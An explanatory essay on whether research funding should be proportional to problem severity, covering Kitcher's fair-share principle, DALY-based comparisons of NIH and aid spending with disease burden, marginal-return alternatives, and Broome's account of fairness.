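# Should effort on a problem be proportional to its severity relative to other solvable problems?

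## What does it mean to match effort to severity, and who says we should?

Governments, charities and research councils don't have enough money to fully fund work on every problem they face, so they need a way to divide their budgets. A common answer is that worse problems should get more. The exact form of this answer is the proportional rule, under which each of a set of comparably solvable problems should get a share of effort equal to its share of their total severity. For example, a disease that causes 10 per cent of all suffering from disease would get 10 per cent of the research budget.

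Most writing on matching effort to severity concerns health research, where at least rough figures exist for both harm and spending. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls his version of the rule the "fair-share principle", and fellow philosopher Joseph Millum calls his the "proportional view". Reiss and Kitcher (2009) give an example in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*: if a respiratory infection causes twice the burden of a particular cancer, and approaches to both look about equally promising, the infection should get about twice the money. The reasoning isn't specific to medicine, and the same rule has appeared in work on risks to human survival.

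### Severity, effort, solvable, relative

Severity means the total harm that a problem causes or threatens. In health research the usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. One disease can do ten times the harm of another because it affects ten times as many people, or because it affects the same number but harms each of them ten times as much. The plain proportional rule treats the two cases alike. Not everyone accepts that, and Millum amends the rule to give extra weight to harm that falls on people who are worse off.

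Effort includes more than money. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, counts scientists and technicians, computing power, laboratory space and research animals among the resources to divide. It also matters whose effort is meant. Reiss and Kitcher write about the proportions of *global* resources, meaning everyone's combined effort. A single foundation that copied those proportions in its own budget would be following a different rule, and possibly a bad one if other funders had already covered some of the problems.

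Whether effort matches severity also depends on the period over which spending is counted. Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, asks whether patients have a claim on this year's budget, on all future spending, or on past and future spending together. He compares sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis, which do comparable damage to the length and quality of patients' lives. Over a decade, US federal funders spent about three times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis. On one view, today's burden figures already include any lasting harm from that neglect, so funders should simply respond to those figures. On the other, patients have a claim to the resources themselves, so funders owe sickle cell patients some extra spending to make up for the past shortfall. Millum leaves this open and proceeds as if there had been no earlier spending.

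Knowing that two problems are solvable is not enough to apply the rule, because one may cost a hundred times more to solve than the other. Proponents therefore compare problems that are *equally* promising. Wang points out that even this leaves some ambiguity. Kitcher uses "tractability" to mean whether science has the means to make progress at all, not whether progress is cheap. Early-stage cancer research with radioactive drugs, for instance, has clear avenues to pursue, but the raw materials are very expensive. Economists and people who compare global causes tend to use the word for something narrower that takes cost into account, the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve.

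The word "relative" means that the rule sets each problem's share of effort but not the total. In a 2004 article, *Global Health and the Scientific Research Agenda*, James Flory and Kitcher suggested that rich countries could keep cancer research at about its current level and enlarge the whole budget until every other disease had its proportional amount. This would require a much larger budget, but nobody would have to take money away from cancer patients.

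### Two problems and eleven units

A small example helps compare the proportional rule with its rivals. Problem A causes ten times the harm of problem B. They are equally solvable, in the sense that a given amount of effort removes the same fraction of either one. There are 11 units of effort to divide between them.

| Rule | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the worst problem | 11 | 0 |
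| Proportional | 10 | 1 |
| Equal | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Equal marginal returns | depends on how returns fall | depends on how returns fall |

The equal split depends on how people count problems. Suppose someone relabels A as ten separate problems, each as harmful as B. An equal split now gives each of the eleven problems one unit, so the old problem A gets 10 units instead of 5.5, although nothing in the world has changed. Sending everything to the worst problem also depends on the count, since after the relabelling all eleven are equally bad. The proportional split gives A 10 units and B 1 however people divide the problems, which is a point in its favour. But it assumes that the harm divides cleanly, and often it doesn't. As Wang notes, research on how to help people stop smoking bears on lung cancer, oesophageal cancer and heart disease, and it is unclear how much of it to count towards each.

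Under the fourth rule, equal marginal returns, a planner moves effort from one problem to another until the next unit would do the same amount of good on every problem that receives effort. The marginal return on a problem is the good that the *next* unit of effort would do. The average return is the good done so far divided by the units used so far. The two differ when returns diminish, meaning that each further unit does less good than the one before. Returns usually diminish because people tend to take the easy gains first.

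Suppose, for example, that A causes the loss of 2,000 years of healthy life and B causes the loss of 200. The first unit of effort on A saves 600 years, the second saves 250, and the next nine save 120, 65, 40, 26, 18, 12, 8, 6 and 4. B is equally solvable, so each unit of effort on it saves a tenth as many years as the corresponding unit on A (60, 25, 12 and so on).

Under the proportional split, the 10 units on A save 1,145 years, an average of about 115 each, and the single unit on B saves 60. The planner can save more years by moving a unit from A to B, despite A's higher average. The tenth unit on A saves only 6 years but would save 25 on B. Those 25 years are the opportunity cost of keeping the unit on A, meaning the good it would have done in its best other use. The planner also moves the ninth unit, which saves 8 years on A and would save 12 as B's third. The planner then stops, with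 8 units on A and 3 on B, because the last unit on each problem now saves 12 years.

With these numbers, the 8 and 3 split saves 1,228 years. The proportional split saves 1,205, equal shares save about 1,197, and putting everything on A saves 1,149. The differences are not large, and they depend entirely on the curve. If returns never fell, so that every unit on A saved 100 years and every unit on B saved 10, the same rule would put all 11 units on A. On a curve between these two, where every doubling of effort does the same amount of good, the best split is exactly 10 and 1. So knowing that A is ten times worse than B and that both are solvable is not enough to find the best split.

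One more term belongs here. A problem is neglected when it receives little effort already. With 10 units on A and 1 on B, another unit is a 10 per cent increase for A and a doubling for B, which is why the smaller problem can be the better place for it. Effective altruists, who try to find where money and work do the most good, often combine neglectedness with the other two ideas in a single product:

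good from one more unit = (good from solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more effort) × (% increase in effort that one unit represents)

The three factors are severity, tractability and neglectedness. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this framework as a guide to marginal resources. The product of the factors ranks problems by where the next unit of effort should go, while the proportional rule describes how total effort should finally be divided. One can therefore consistently hold that A should have far more effort than B and that the next unit should go to B.

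### Who holds the rule

Kitcher has held this principle longest and stated it most clearly. In their 2004 article, Flory and Kitcher compared the share of the world's health research budget that went to malaria and tuberculosis with the two diseases' share of deaths, and then with their share of DALYs. Both times they concluded that research on these diseases was not getting its fair share. Kitcher restated the principle in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), in a passage that Wang quotes. "Waiving considerations of tractability", he wrote, research should treat each disease "according to its contribution to the total suffering caused by disease". Waiving tractability makes the ideal simple, but the ideal then doesn't help us choose between two diseases when research on one is more promising, as is the case for most pairs.

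Kitcher estimated that many diseases that kill or disable poor people receive around one hundredth of their fair share of support. A shortfall that large would also look wrong under equal shares, and probably under equal marginal returns. The proportional rule may have met so little scrutiny partly because the complaint its proponents most wanted to make hardly depended on the rule's exact form.

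The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made the same complaint in a 2008 column for Project Syndicate. He wrote that in an ideal world, spending on medical research into a disease would be proportional to its seriousness and to the number of people who have it. He gave no argument for this and turned to a remedy, the Health Impact Fund, proposed by Aidan Hollis and Thomas Pogge. Governments would pay drug companies according to how much their products reduced death and disability. This standard differs from the one he began with, because a company paid for each year of healthy life it saves has a reason to work on the disease where its next dollar saves the most years, which may not be the disease with the largest burden. Singer expected the two to coincide because he thought a breakthrough drug does the most good where a disease kills the most people.

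Others judge research spending by the rule without arguing for it. Researchers have compared spending with the burden of disease in Australia, Canada, China, Norway, Britain and the United States, and many of them treat a mismatch as a fault. Millum adds that few of these researchers want an exact match, since they accept that some diseases offer better scientific opportunities than others. Yao and colleagues, who built an index of such mismatches in 2015, were unusually explicit in assuming that society benefits most when research money follows the burden each illness imposes.

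Outside health, the philosopher Toby Ord adopted a "Principle of Proportionality" in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival and long-term potential. Ord's ideal global portfolio gives each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. Including the second case makes his principle much broader than Kitcher's. Ord credits the point to Owen Cotton-Barratt in an endnote. *A Critique of The Precipice* traces it to what appears to be the original article and reports that Cotton-Barratt offered the rule as a conjecture, without a proof.

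Millum similarly found that the proportional view was widely accepted in the health literature, but that no one had fully specified it or defended the value judgement behind it. He set out to do both.

### Two reasons for one rule

People who agree on the rule sometimes hold it for different reasons. One reason is fairness. As Millum reconstructs the argument, each person has a claim on research resources in proportion to the burden of their disease, so a funder who gives a disease less than its share wrongs the people who have it. Kitcher's name for the rule, the "fair-share principle", also suggests fairness, but his argument is based on democracy. He holds that research should pursue the goals well-informed people would endorse if they deliberated together and took one another's needs seriously, and that no research programme meets this standard unless it follows the principle. The other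 reason is the belief that proportional funding does the most good, which Yao and colleagues assumed.

Writers can easily shift from one reason to the other. The US National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) starts by saying that investment should in principle follow the diseases with the highest burden and unmet need, which is close to the proportional rule. A page later, the committee's stated objective is that society should invest up to the point where the marginal cost equals the expected marginal social benefit. This is a marginal rule, and it can lead to a different budget.

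The invented numbers for A and B show why the reasons for the rule need separate tests. Proportional shares saved 1,205 years of healthy life, and the best split saved 1,228. Anyone who supports the rule because it does the most good has to give it up in that case, but someone who supports it because each patient has a claim can accept losing 23 years to treat the people with problem A fairly. To change that person's mind, a critic would have to show that fairness does not require proportional shares.

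## How is severity measured, and how closely does spending follow it?

People who apply the proportional rule, whether for fairness or to do the most good, need a figure for each problem's share of the total harm. In health, many use the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the deaths and lost years of healthy life from 375 diseases and injuries. Any such figure depends on how people decide what counts as harm, whose harm counts and at what date to measure it.

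### Deaths, healthy years and money

The simplest measure is the number of deaths, but it misses diseases that disable people without killing them, such as osteoarthritis. Years of life lost gives more weight to deaths at young ages but also misses disability. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) include both death and disability. They are the years people lose by dying before a reference life expectancy plus the years they live in ill health, with years of ill health given more weight the more disabling the condition is.

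The choice of measure can reverse which of two diseases ranks as more severe. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compares several measures for 29 conditions with spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. The table shows six of these conditions, with burden figures for North America in 2004 and NIH spending for 2006. The last column is spending divided by DALYs.

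| Condition | People affected | Deaths | DALYs | NIH spending | Spending per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 8.2 million | 1,000 | 4.56 million | $335 million | $73 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 2.3 million | 531,000 | 3.05 million | $398 million | $131 |
| Lung cancer | 0.7 million | 181,000 | 1.38 million | $266 million | $192 |
| Dental and oral disorders | 41.2 million | close to 0 | 0.27 million | $413 million | $1,550 |
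| AIDS | 1.3 million | 14,000 | 0.58 million | $2,902 million | $4,980 |
| Tuberculosis | 11,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | $150 million | $15,000 |

The NIH spent more than a hundred times as much per death on depression as on lung cancer, but less than half as much per DALY. A critic who counts deaths would therefore move money from depression to lung cancer, and one who counts DALYs would do the reverse. If severity were measured by the number of people affected, dental disorders would warrant the most funding of the 29 conditions.

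Harm could also include financial loss. Millum notes that in low-income countries, chronic illness appears to predict which households face catastrophic health costs, so counting financial loss might strengthen the case for research on chronic diseases. He leaves open whether to count such losses or the strain on people who care for the sick. He uses the DALY because it is perhaps the most common measure, and says his argument would work with any other.

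### Whose harm, and when

Tuberculosis causes 0.08 per cent of the DALYs in rich countries, 3.4 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and nearly 2 per cent worldwide. A funder in a rich country must therefore decide what it owes to people abroad before applying the rule to tuberculosis. If a government's duties are mainly to its own citizens, the disease should get almost none of the funding. If people have similar claims on a government wherever they live, as cosmopolitans hold, it should get close to 2 per cent. Millum favours some form of cosmopolitanism but doesn't argue for it in his paper. The choice also affects funding for infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional conditions as a group, which make up 5 per cent of the burden in rich countries and 26 per cent worldwide.

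Whether the NIH's spending on tuberculosis looks far too high or too low depends on whether severity is measured by disease burden in the United States or worldwide. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, put that spending at $488 million in 2019, or 1.2 per cent of the agency's budget. Tuberculosis caused about 0.02 per cent of DALYs in the United States that year, so the NIH spent more than fifty times what would be proportional to the national burden, but about two-thirds of what would be proportional to the global burden.

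Measured severity also depends on the date chosen. Most researchers compare spending with the burden at roughly the same time, often with a gap of two years to allow funders to react. But research takes much longer than that to help patients. A new antibiotic, for example, needs laboratory work, clinical trials and approval before doctors can start prescribing it. Because research can only reduce future harm, Millum thinks funders should look at the burden when the benefits arrive. Dementia caused 2 million deaths in 2016, or 3.5 per cent of the world total. The World Health Organization (WHO) projected 3.3 million deaths (4.8 per cent) in 2030, 5.4 million (6.3 per cent) in 2045 and 7.3 million (7.1 per cent) in 2060. A funder who allocated money in proportion to deaths would therefore give dementia about twice the share if they used the 2060 projection instead of the 2016 figure.

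No single year suits all research, however. Hospitals can almost immediately use a study of how best to stop an outbreak of drug-resistant bacteria, while basic science may take decades to help anyone. Pierson (2024), in *Accounting for future populations in health research*, argues that funders should fairly account for the needs of the future people who will benefit from today's research. She says they should add up each disease's expected burden from the time research could first bring benefits, with no end date, and divide the money in proportion to those totals.

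Allocating funds by future burden depends heavily on forecasts, which become less reliable the further ahead they go. Forecasters must also assume something about the results of current research. Suppose a funder expects scientists to cure a disease by 2040 and so counts no burden from it after that year. The disease's share of the budget falls, and the funder cuts the research that was expected to produce the cure. To avoid this, funders would need to forecast the burden that would remain *without* the research they are deciding whether to fund.

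Faheem Farooq and colleagues (2020) added up a decade of US federal and foundation grants for research on sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis. The federal government spent about three times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis. Counting private money as well, funders spent $10,592 a year per patient on cystic fibrosis and $943 on sickle cell disease, according to figures from the same study, cited in Pierson and Millum's *Health Research Priority Setting* (2021). Since the two diseases do comparable harm to each patient, the proportional rule would require roughly equal spending per patient. Cystic fibrosis mainly affects white patients and sickle cell disease disproportionately affects Black patients, so the shortfall fell on a group already at a disadvantage.

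In a 2025 draft, Wang suggests that well-informed citizens who took past neglect seriously might give malaria and tuberculosis more than their proportional share. If she is right, Kitcher's argument from democratic deliberation may not lead to his principle.

### What the comparisons have found

The best-known claim about research spending is the "10/90 gap". From the 1990s, the Global Forum for Health Research, which promoted research on diseases of poorer countries, used the phrase to say that less than 10 per cent of the world's health research money went to conditions causing 90 per cent of the disease burden. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts*, note that researchers have disputed the exact basis for these numbers. Pierson and Millum give a later, less extreme estimate. They report that the "neglected diseases" of low- and middle-income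 countries caused 13.5 per cent of global DALYs but received well under 2 per cent of research funding in 2018, less than a sixth of a proportional share.

The longest series of comparisons concerns the NIH. Cary Gross and colleagues (1999) compared NIH funding for 29 conditions in 1996 with the burden of each in 1994. Funding had no relation to the number of new cases or the number of people affected, and only a weak relation to deaths and years of life lost. DALYs predicted funding best, but explained only 39 per cent of the variation between conditions. In 1998 the Institute of Medicine, which Congress had asked to review the NIH's priorities, recommended more attention to burden. Gillum and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2006 and found that US DALYs explained 33 per cent of the variation and global DALYs 30 per cent. Ballreich and colleagues found 29 per cent for 46 diseases in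 2019.

These percentages measure how closely funding follows burden, not whether it is proportional to burden. If every doubling of burden brought exactly 40 per cent more money, burden would explain all of the variation in funding, but funding would still not be proportional. The slope, or how much funding rises with burden, is a better test. The NIH tends to spend more on worse diseases, but by much less than proportionality requires. In 2006, a disease with twice the burden of another got about 37 per cent more money instead of 100 per cent more. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 16 to 63 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. In 2019, a disease with ten times the burden of another got about 3.5 times the money.

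More recently, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found a much weaker match in *The persistence of very low correlations*. They compared five measures of burden with NIH funding for 26 conditions, leaving out HIV/AIDS because its funding was such an outlier. In 2019 no measure explained more than about 5 per cent of the variation in funding. The earlier figure of 29 per cent is also for 2019, so the difference is not a decline over time. Carter and Gevorkian used a different list of diseases and plain percentage shares, so a few very large budgets or burdens could dominate the result. The earlier researchers used logarithms, which reduce the influence of such extremes.

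Dementia had one of those large budgets. Between 2008 and 2019, NIH funding for it rose from $530 million to about $2.4 billion, adjusted for inflation, while its share of US DALYs stayed at 1.8 per cent. Carter and Gevorkian regard this as a political decision that made the allocation less efficient. The increase is easier to justify by Pierson's standard, because the burden of dementia will probably grow. Still, dementia got 6.1 per cent of the NIH budget in 2019, more than three times its share of the burden, so its share of funding would be larger even if its share of the burden doubled.

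Mental illness tends to receive less funding than its burden would predict. Depression had the largest shortfall of any condition in the 2006 comparison, $719 million below the level its DALYs predicted. In Denmark, Emil Madsen and Jens Peter Andersen (2024) found that dysthymia (a long-lasting form of depression) and alcohol use disorders received less than their share, as did stroke. Mismatches also appear within a single branch of medicine. *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases*, from January 2026, reports a correlation of only 0.32 between skin diseases' shares of DALYs and their shares of NIH skin research money. Melanoma received nearly four times its proportional share.

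Data on worldwide research spending are patchy, so Schmallenbach and colleagues counted papers instead. They sorted 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 into 16 groups of diseases and compared each group's share of papers with its share of global DALYs. Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had a larger share of papers than of DALYs, while cardiovascular diseases, respiratory infections and disorders of mothers and newborns had a smaller one. Counting papers is a rough way to measure effort, because a small laboratory study counts as much as a huge clinical trial, but it allows a comparison over two decades.

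The overall mismatch fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because the burden of infectious diseases and other conditions of poverty fell. Researchers barely changed what they worked on. When Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the mismatch with every disease's share of research fixed at its 1999 level, they found almost the same decline. For non-communicable diseases, the mismatch grew. Schmallenbach and colleagues project that the overall mismatch will be about 50 per cent wider in 2050 than in 2021, and wider still if the US government stops funding research led from abroad. US public money has supported 41 per cent of the papers on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections led from sub-Saharan Africa.

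This history complicates the case for matching research to burden, because the burden of several under-researched diseases fell a great deal without any increase in their share of research. Wider use of existing treatments and other factors may explain much of the decline. Schmallenbach and colleagues reply that the burden might have fallen further if these diseases had received a larger share of research, which is possible but hard to test.

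Health *aid* leans in the opposite direction from research. David Stuckler and colleagues (2008) compared the WHO's spending with the burden of disease worldwide and in two contrasting regions, Africa and the Western Pacific. In 2006–07 the organisation gave 87 per cent of the money to infectious diseases, 12 per cent to non-communicable diseases and less than 1 per cent to injuries and violence. (Millum describes this as the WHO's research budget, and Wang as its total budget.)

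Aid from governments and international funds still looks similar. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* (Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022, and found $332 billion for specific diseases. Non-communicable diseases caused 59.5 per cent of the global burden and received 2.5 per cent of this money. HIV and other sexually transmitted infections caused 6 per cent and received 34 per cent. For a given disease, though, donors often sent more money per person to the countries where the disease burden was higher. The rank correlation between aid and burden was 0.71 for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, and 0.78 for malaria and neglected tropical diseases.

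Malaria and neglected tropical diseases received 12 per cent of health aid for 5 per cent of the burden, but Flory and Kitcher complained that malaria got far too little research. Applying the rule to all effort on a disease would require adding together research, aid, treatment and what poor countries' own governments and households spend, which none of these comparisons does.

### What funders ask reviewers to consider

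Ballreich and colleagues found that the best predictor of the NIH's funding for a disease in 2019 was its funding for that disease in 2008, which alone explained 88 per cent of the variation. Adding disease burden explained almost no more of it, and diseases whose burden had grown were hardly more likely to have gained funding.

How funders choose grants may be part of the explanation. In 2017, more than three-quarters of new NIH research grants went to projects that scientists had proposed themselves, outside any call for work on a particular topic. Pierson and Millum studied how ten of the largest public and charitable funders judge such proposals. These ten accounted for about 40 per cent of public and philanthropic spending on health research in 2013. Pierson and Millum read the funders' instructions to reviewers, asked each organisation for anything they had missed, and scored the documents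 against a checklist of ethical principles for setting priorities.

None of the ten funders told reviewers to consider how many people have the disease. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council told its reviewers not to judge a study's significance by how common the condition is. Only Cancer Research UK appeared to consider severity per person, through a stated interest in cancers of unmet need such as those of the brain and pancreas. Six funders mentioned the importance of the health problem in more general terms. All ten asked about the proposal's scientific merit, the quality of the researchers and their institution, and the cost. NIH applicants had to state how their work was relevant to public health, but reviewers didn't assess the statement.

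If reviewers pick the best science from the proposals they receive, money will tend to go to fields that already have many good scientists, who will train others in the same field. Outside pressure also affects where money goes. Gillum and colleagues found that conditions whose charities raised more money also tended to get more from the NIH.

Funders could correct for this elsewhere, for example by reserving money for particular diseases. Pierson and Millum saw no sign that funders did so systematically, but their study covered only one stage of the process and left out the separate institutes within bodies like the NIH. Research can shift quickly when funders want it to, as it did during the pandemic. The share of disease research papers on respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the group that includes COVID-19, rose from 3 per cent in 2019 to between 12 and 14 per cent in the next two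 years.

### Do burden figures hide social causes?

All these comparisons rely on a list of diseases, which Wang argues distorts priorities. The Global Burden of Disease study assigns each death and each DALY to exactly one cause, so the causes add up to 100 per cent. If someone dies with both HIV and tuberculosis, the study counts the death under HIV. The practice goes back to death certificates, on which doctors had to name a single cause. They named biological causes, such as an infection or a failing organ. Smoking, poverty and poor schooling act earlier and contribute to many diseases, but they have no share of their own in a table where the diseases already add up to 100 per cent.

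If a funder divides its budget in proportion to such a table, each disease has its own budget line, and most people will take the lung cancer line to mean research on tumours and drugs. Research on helping people quit smoking has no line of its own. Wang points out that the managers of the separate budgets might all pay for it or might all leave it to someone else. She thinks the rule therefore favours biomedical research over public health research, and that this is unfair because social causes do the most damage to disadvantaged people. In her 2025 draft, she notes that UK funders put 17 per cent of their health research money into the biological causes of disease and 1 per cent into psychological, social and economic causes.

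Public health research doesn't always help the worst-off most, which complicates the point about fairness. Wang herself mentions that in rich countries, programmes to help people stop smoking are more likely to benefit those of higher social status. Whether a shift towards social causes would narrow health gaps depends on which programmes it produces.

Wang ended her 2025 draft by saying that the fair-share principle should be abandoned. In the published version (2026), she keeps it as a starting point for discussion, provided that people apply it to a broader table. She suggests several parallel versions of the burden study, including one that lists causes such as smoking and educational attainment alongside diseases.

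A broader table would make social causes easier to see, but it wouldn't determine their proportional share of funding. Imagine that lung cancer causes 100,000 DALYs in a country, and that 80,000 of these would not have occurred without smoking. Both the smoking and the tumour were necessary for those 80,000. An epidemiologist who adds smoking to the table could credit it with all of them, half of them or none, and the budget for tumour research would change each time. Counting them in full under both headings avoids the choice, but the shares then add up to more than 100 per cent and can't be used to divide a budget. Wang accepts that the total has to stay at 100 per cent and that the split will reflect people's values.

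When causes overlap, adding another cause to the table changes the budget under the proportional rule, even though nothing in the world has changed. The rule therefore loses one of its advantages over equal shares, which is that its allocations don't depend on how people divide up the problems.

A funder can avoid having to decide the "real" cause of a death by comparing projects. It could estimate how many healthy years a study of ways to quit smoking would be likely to save across all diseases, and how many a new lung cancer drug would save for the same money. This approach departs from the proportional rule and moves towards comparing marginal returns.

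### When a mismatch is not a mistake

Stürenburg and colleagues say outright that they are describing a divergence and not proving that donors have misallocated money.

The size of a problem is a poor guide to whether it needs research. Road injuries cause 2 to 3 per cent of the global burden, but Wang doubts that they should get that share of a health research budget, because safer roads, seat belts and lower speed limits would prevent many of them. The same may be true where good treatments or preventive measures already exist and the difficulty is getting people to use them.

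Research on one disease can also help people with another. Carter and Gevorkian, who are otherwise critical of the NIH, note that HIV drugs led to similar treatments for hepatitis C, and that HIV research taught scientists much about the immune system. Burden tables don't include these benefits. Basic science made up about 55 per cent of NIH spending in the period that Gillum and colleagues studied, and much of it can't be assigned to a particular disease. A public funder may also reasonably spend less on research that others already pay for, such as cancer research in Britain, which has several other funders.

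Funding for a disease can go from below what its burden predicts to above it without any change in policy. In 1996 the NIH spent $124 million less on perinatal conditions, which affect babies around the time of birth, than their burden predicted. By 2006 it was spending $297 million more than predicted. Gillum and colleagues found that this funding had only grown in line with the NIH budget as a whole, and that the main change was a 55 per cent fall in the conditions' burden. The burden figures alone aren't enough to tell whether a funder should cut research after such a success or continue work that is going well.

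People usually defend a mismatch between spending and severity by saying that research on some diseases is more promising. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that this explains the NIH's pattern, because the prospects for different diseases must have changed a good deal in a decade, yet the division of money hardly did. Their argument is strong evidence that habit plays a large part. It doesn't show which diseases get too much money, because an allocation that nobody has reconsidered may still be reasonable.

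The NIH's average pattern is close to the best split in the invented example of problems A and B. In 2019, a disease with ten times the burden got about 3.5 times the money on average. That ratio would put roughly 8.6 of the 11 units on A and 2.4 on B, while the split that saved the most healthy years was 8 and 3. The match is a coincidence, since the example's numbers were made up, and the average hides extremes such as $4,980 per DALY for AIDS and $73 for depression. But because the best split may not be proportional, a critic who cares about results can't treat distance from proportional shares as a measure of waste. To show that the NIH should move money from AIDS to depression, the critic would need to estimate what the next million dollars would achieve for each.

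## Does fairness require proportional shares?

People who support the proportional rule because they think it is fair have to explain why funders owe patients shares of this particular size, though they don't have to estimate what the next million dollars would achieve for each disease. The obvious theory for them to use is the philosopher John Broome's. In his 1990 paper *Fairness*, he wrote that fairness requires "that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength".

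### What Broome means by a claim

For Broome, a claim to a good is a duty owed to the person who would receive it, not just any reason for giving it to them. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of needing an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour you have helped before may owe you an onion, but hardly anyone else does, however much you need it. Ill people, by contrast, have a claim to see a doctor.

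In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) illustrate the principle with a debtor, Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. He has promised to repay both, so their claims are equally strong and he should repay the same fraction of each debt, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. Claims can also differ in strength. If Anna works one day a week on a joint project and Beta works three, Beta's claim to the proceeds is three times as strong, so she should get three times as much.

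Fairness in this sense concerns only how one claimant does relative to the others. Broome treats the amount of good done as a separate matter that can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. Piller explains that claims aren't added together on this account, so five equal claims on one side don't make it fairer to choose that side.

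### From patients' claims to a research budget

Broome's principle leads to the proportional rule if every patient has a claim to a share of the research budget and the strength of that claim is proportional to the severity of their illness. Suppose 75 patients have disease A and 25 have disease B, and each loses 30 years of healthy life. Their claims are equal, so each should get $120,000 of a $12 million budget. That puts $9 million into A and $3 million into B, which matches each disease's share of total severity. If A were twice as bad for each patient, each patient with A would have a claim to twice as much money as a patient with B, and funding would still match severity.

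Broome names needs, rights and debts of gratitude as possible sources of a claim's strength and leaves the list open, so he doesn't hold that severity alone determines it. He also doesn't think that a claim must be stronger because satisfying it would do more good. In *Fairness*, Hooker (2005) discusses a case of Broome's in which a treatment would give either of two patients another twenty years of life, but one of them has a permanent disability. Twenty years without a disability may be the larger benefit, yet Broome thinks a policy of choosing the able-bodied patient would be unfair to the disabled one.

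Fair shares also depend on what people have a claim to. Piller points out that if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to scarce treatment than an old one, but if their claim is to medical attention, age makes no difference. A funder who measures severity in DALYs already favors the young, because they have more years to lose.

The assumption that patients have a claim to money is harder to defend, because research can't be divided into portions like food. A new drug for disease A can help all 75 patients, so each of them benefits from the whole $9 million, not just a $120,000 share. Suppose that every $1 million of research on a disease gives each patient who has it one more year of healthy life. The proportional split then gives nine years to each patient with A and three to each patient with B, although they were equally ill. If their claims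 are to better health, this is unfair by Broome's standard, and the fair split is $6 million for each disease. More generally, funding would have to follow severity per person and ignore how many people have the disease.

Few people would accept setting a budget that way, since a disease with one patient would get as much as an equally severe disease with a million. Broome can avoid this result by saying that the good of helping more people outweighs the unfairness, as it does when one can save five people instead of one. But then the total good is what justifies the extra money for the common disease, and there is no reason to expect that weighing fairness against the total good would give exactly 9 and 3.

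Surveys suggest that people judge a division by its results when needs are at stake. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, describes an experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel in which respondents divided grapefruit and avocados between two people who got different amounts of a vitamin from each fruit. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the division that gave both people the same amount of the vitamin. When the two people differed in how much they enjoyed the fruit, the most popular division was the one that produced the most pleasure overall, even though one person got twice as much as the other. The experiment involved only two people, so it doesn't show how much weight the number of people in need should get. Other studies that Miller reviews found that people give needs priority but will give up some of that priority for large gains in efficiency. He concludes that no single formula captures what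 people consider fair when distributing goods by need.

### Objections to the principle itself

Hooker thinks Broome is wrong to make fairness purely comparative. He imagines promising to pay Jack and Jill £50 each and then burning all the money. Both get nothing, so on Broome's account he has treated them fairly. Hooker replies that fairness requires satisfying claims as far as possible as well as proportionately. Broome agrees that people should satisfy claims, but doesn't count this as part of fairness. Piller defends Broome with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser reportedly said afterwards that the beating was unjust but not unfair, because the police beat everyone.

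The proportional rule has the same feature. A government satisfies it by spending nothing on research, or by correcting an imbalance by cutting cancer research and keeping the money. Flory and Kitcher proposed enlarging the whole budget instead, but that requires a further reason, such as a duty to help patients or the good the research would do.

Wintein and Heilmann side with Hooker and add a distinction that helps with research budgets. A claim has an amount, which is how much would satisfy it in full, and a strength, which is how much reason there is to satisfy it compared with other claims. Each person's basic share is then:

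share of the money = (strength × amount) ÷ (sum of strength × amount for all claimants)

Wintein and Heilmann also hold that nobody should receive more than their claim. Suppose Romeo has 80 and owes 20 to Abram, 60 to Benvolio and 40 to Capulet, and Abram's greater need makes his claim twice as strong as the others'. The formula would give Abram 22.86, which is more than he is owed. Wintein and Heilmann would pay him 20 and divide the remaining 60 between Benvolio and Capulet, giving them 36 and 24. A research funder could face the same situation if a severe disease had too few worthwhile projects to use up its share.

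Hooker also objects to Broome's treatment of weak claims. Broome says that a weaker claim should get some satisfaction even when it competes with a stronger one. When only one person can have the good, he suggests a lottery that gives better odds to the person with the stronger claim. Hooker imagines that you need a medicine to save your life and he needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, a weighted lottery would give him roughly a one in a thousand chance, which seems absurd. Piller answers that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery here. The lottery treats both people in proportion to their claims, but it also risks a very unfair result, and when the claims are this unequal it is fairer to give the medicine to the person with the stronger one. When the claims are nearly equal, he thinks a lottery is fairer.

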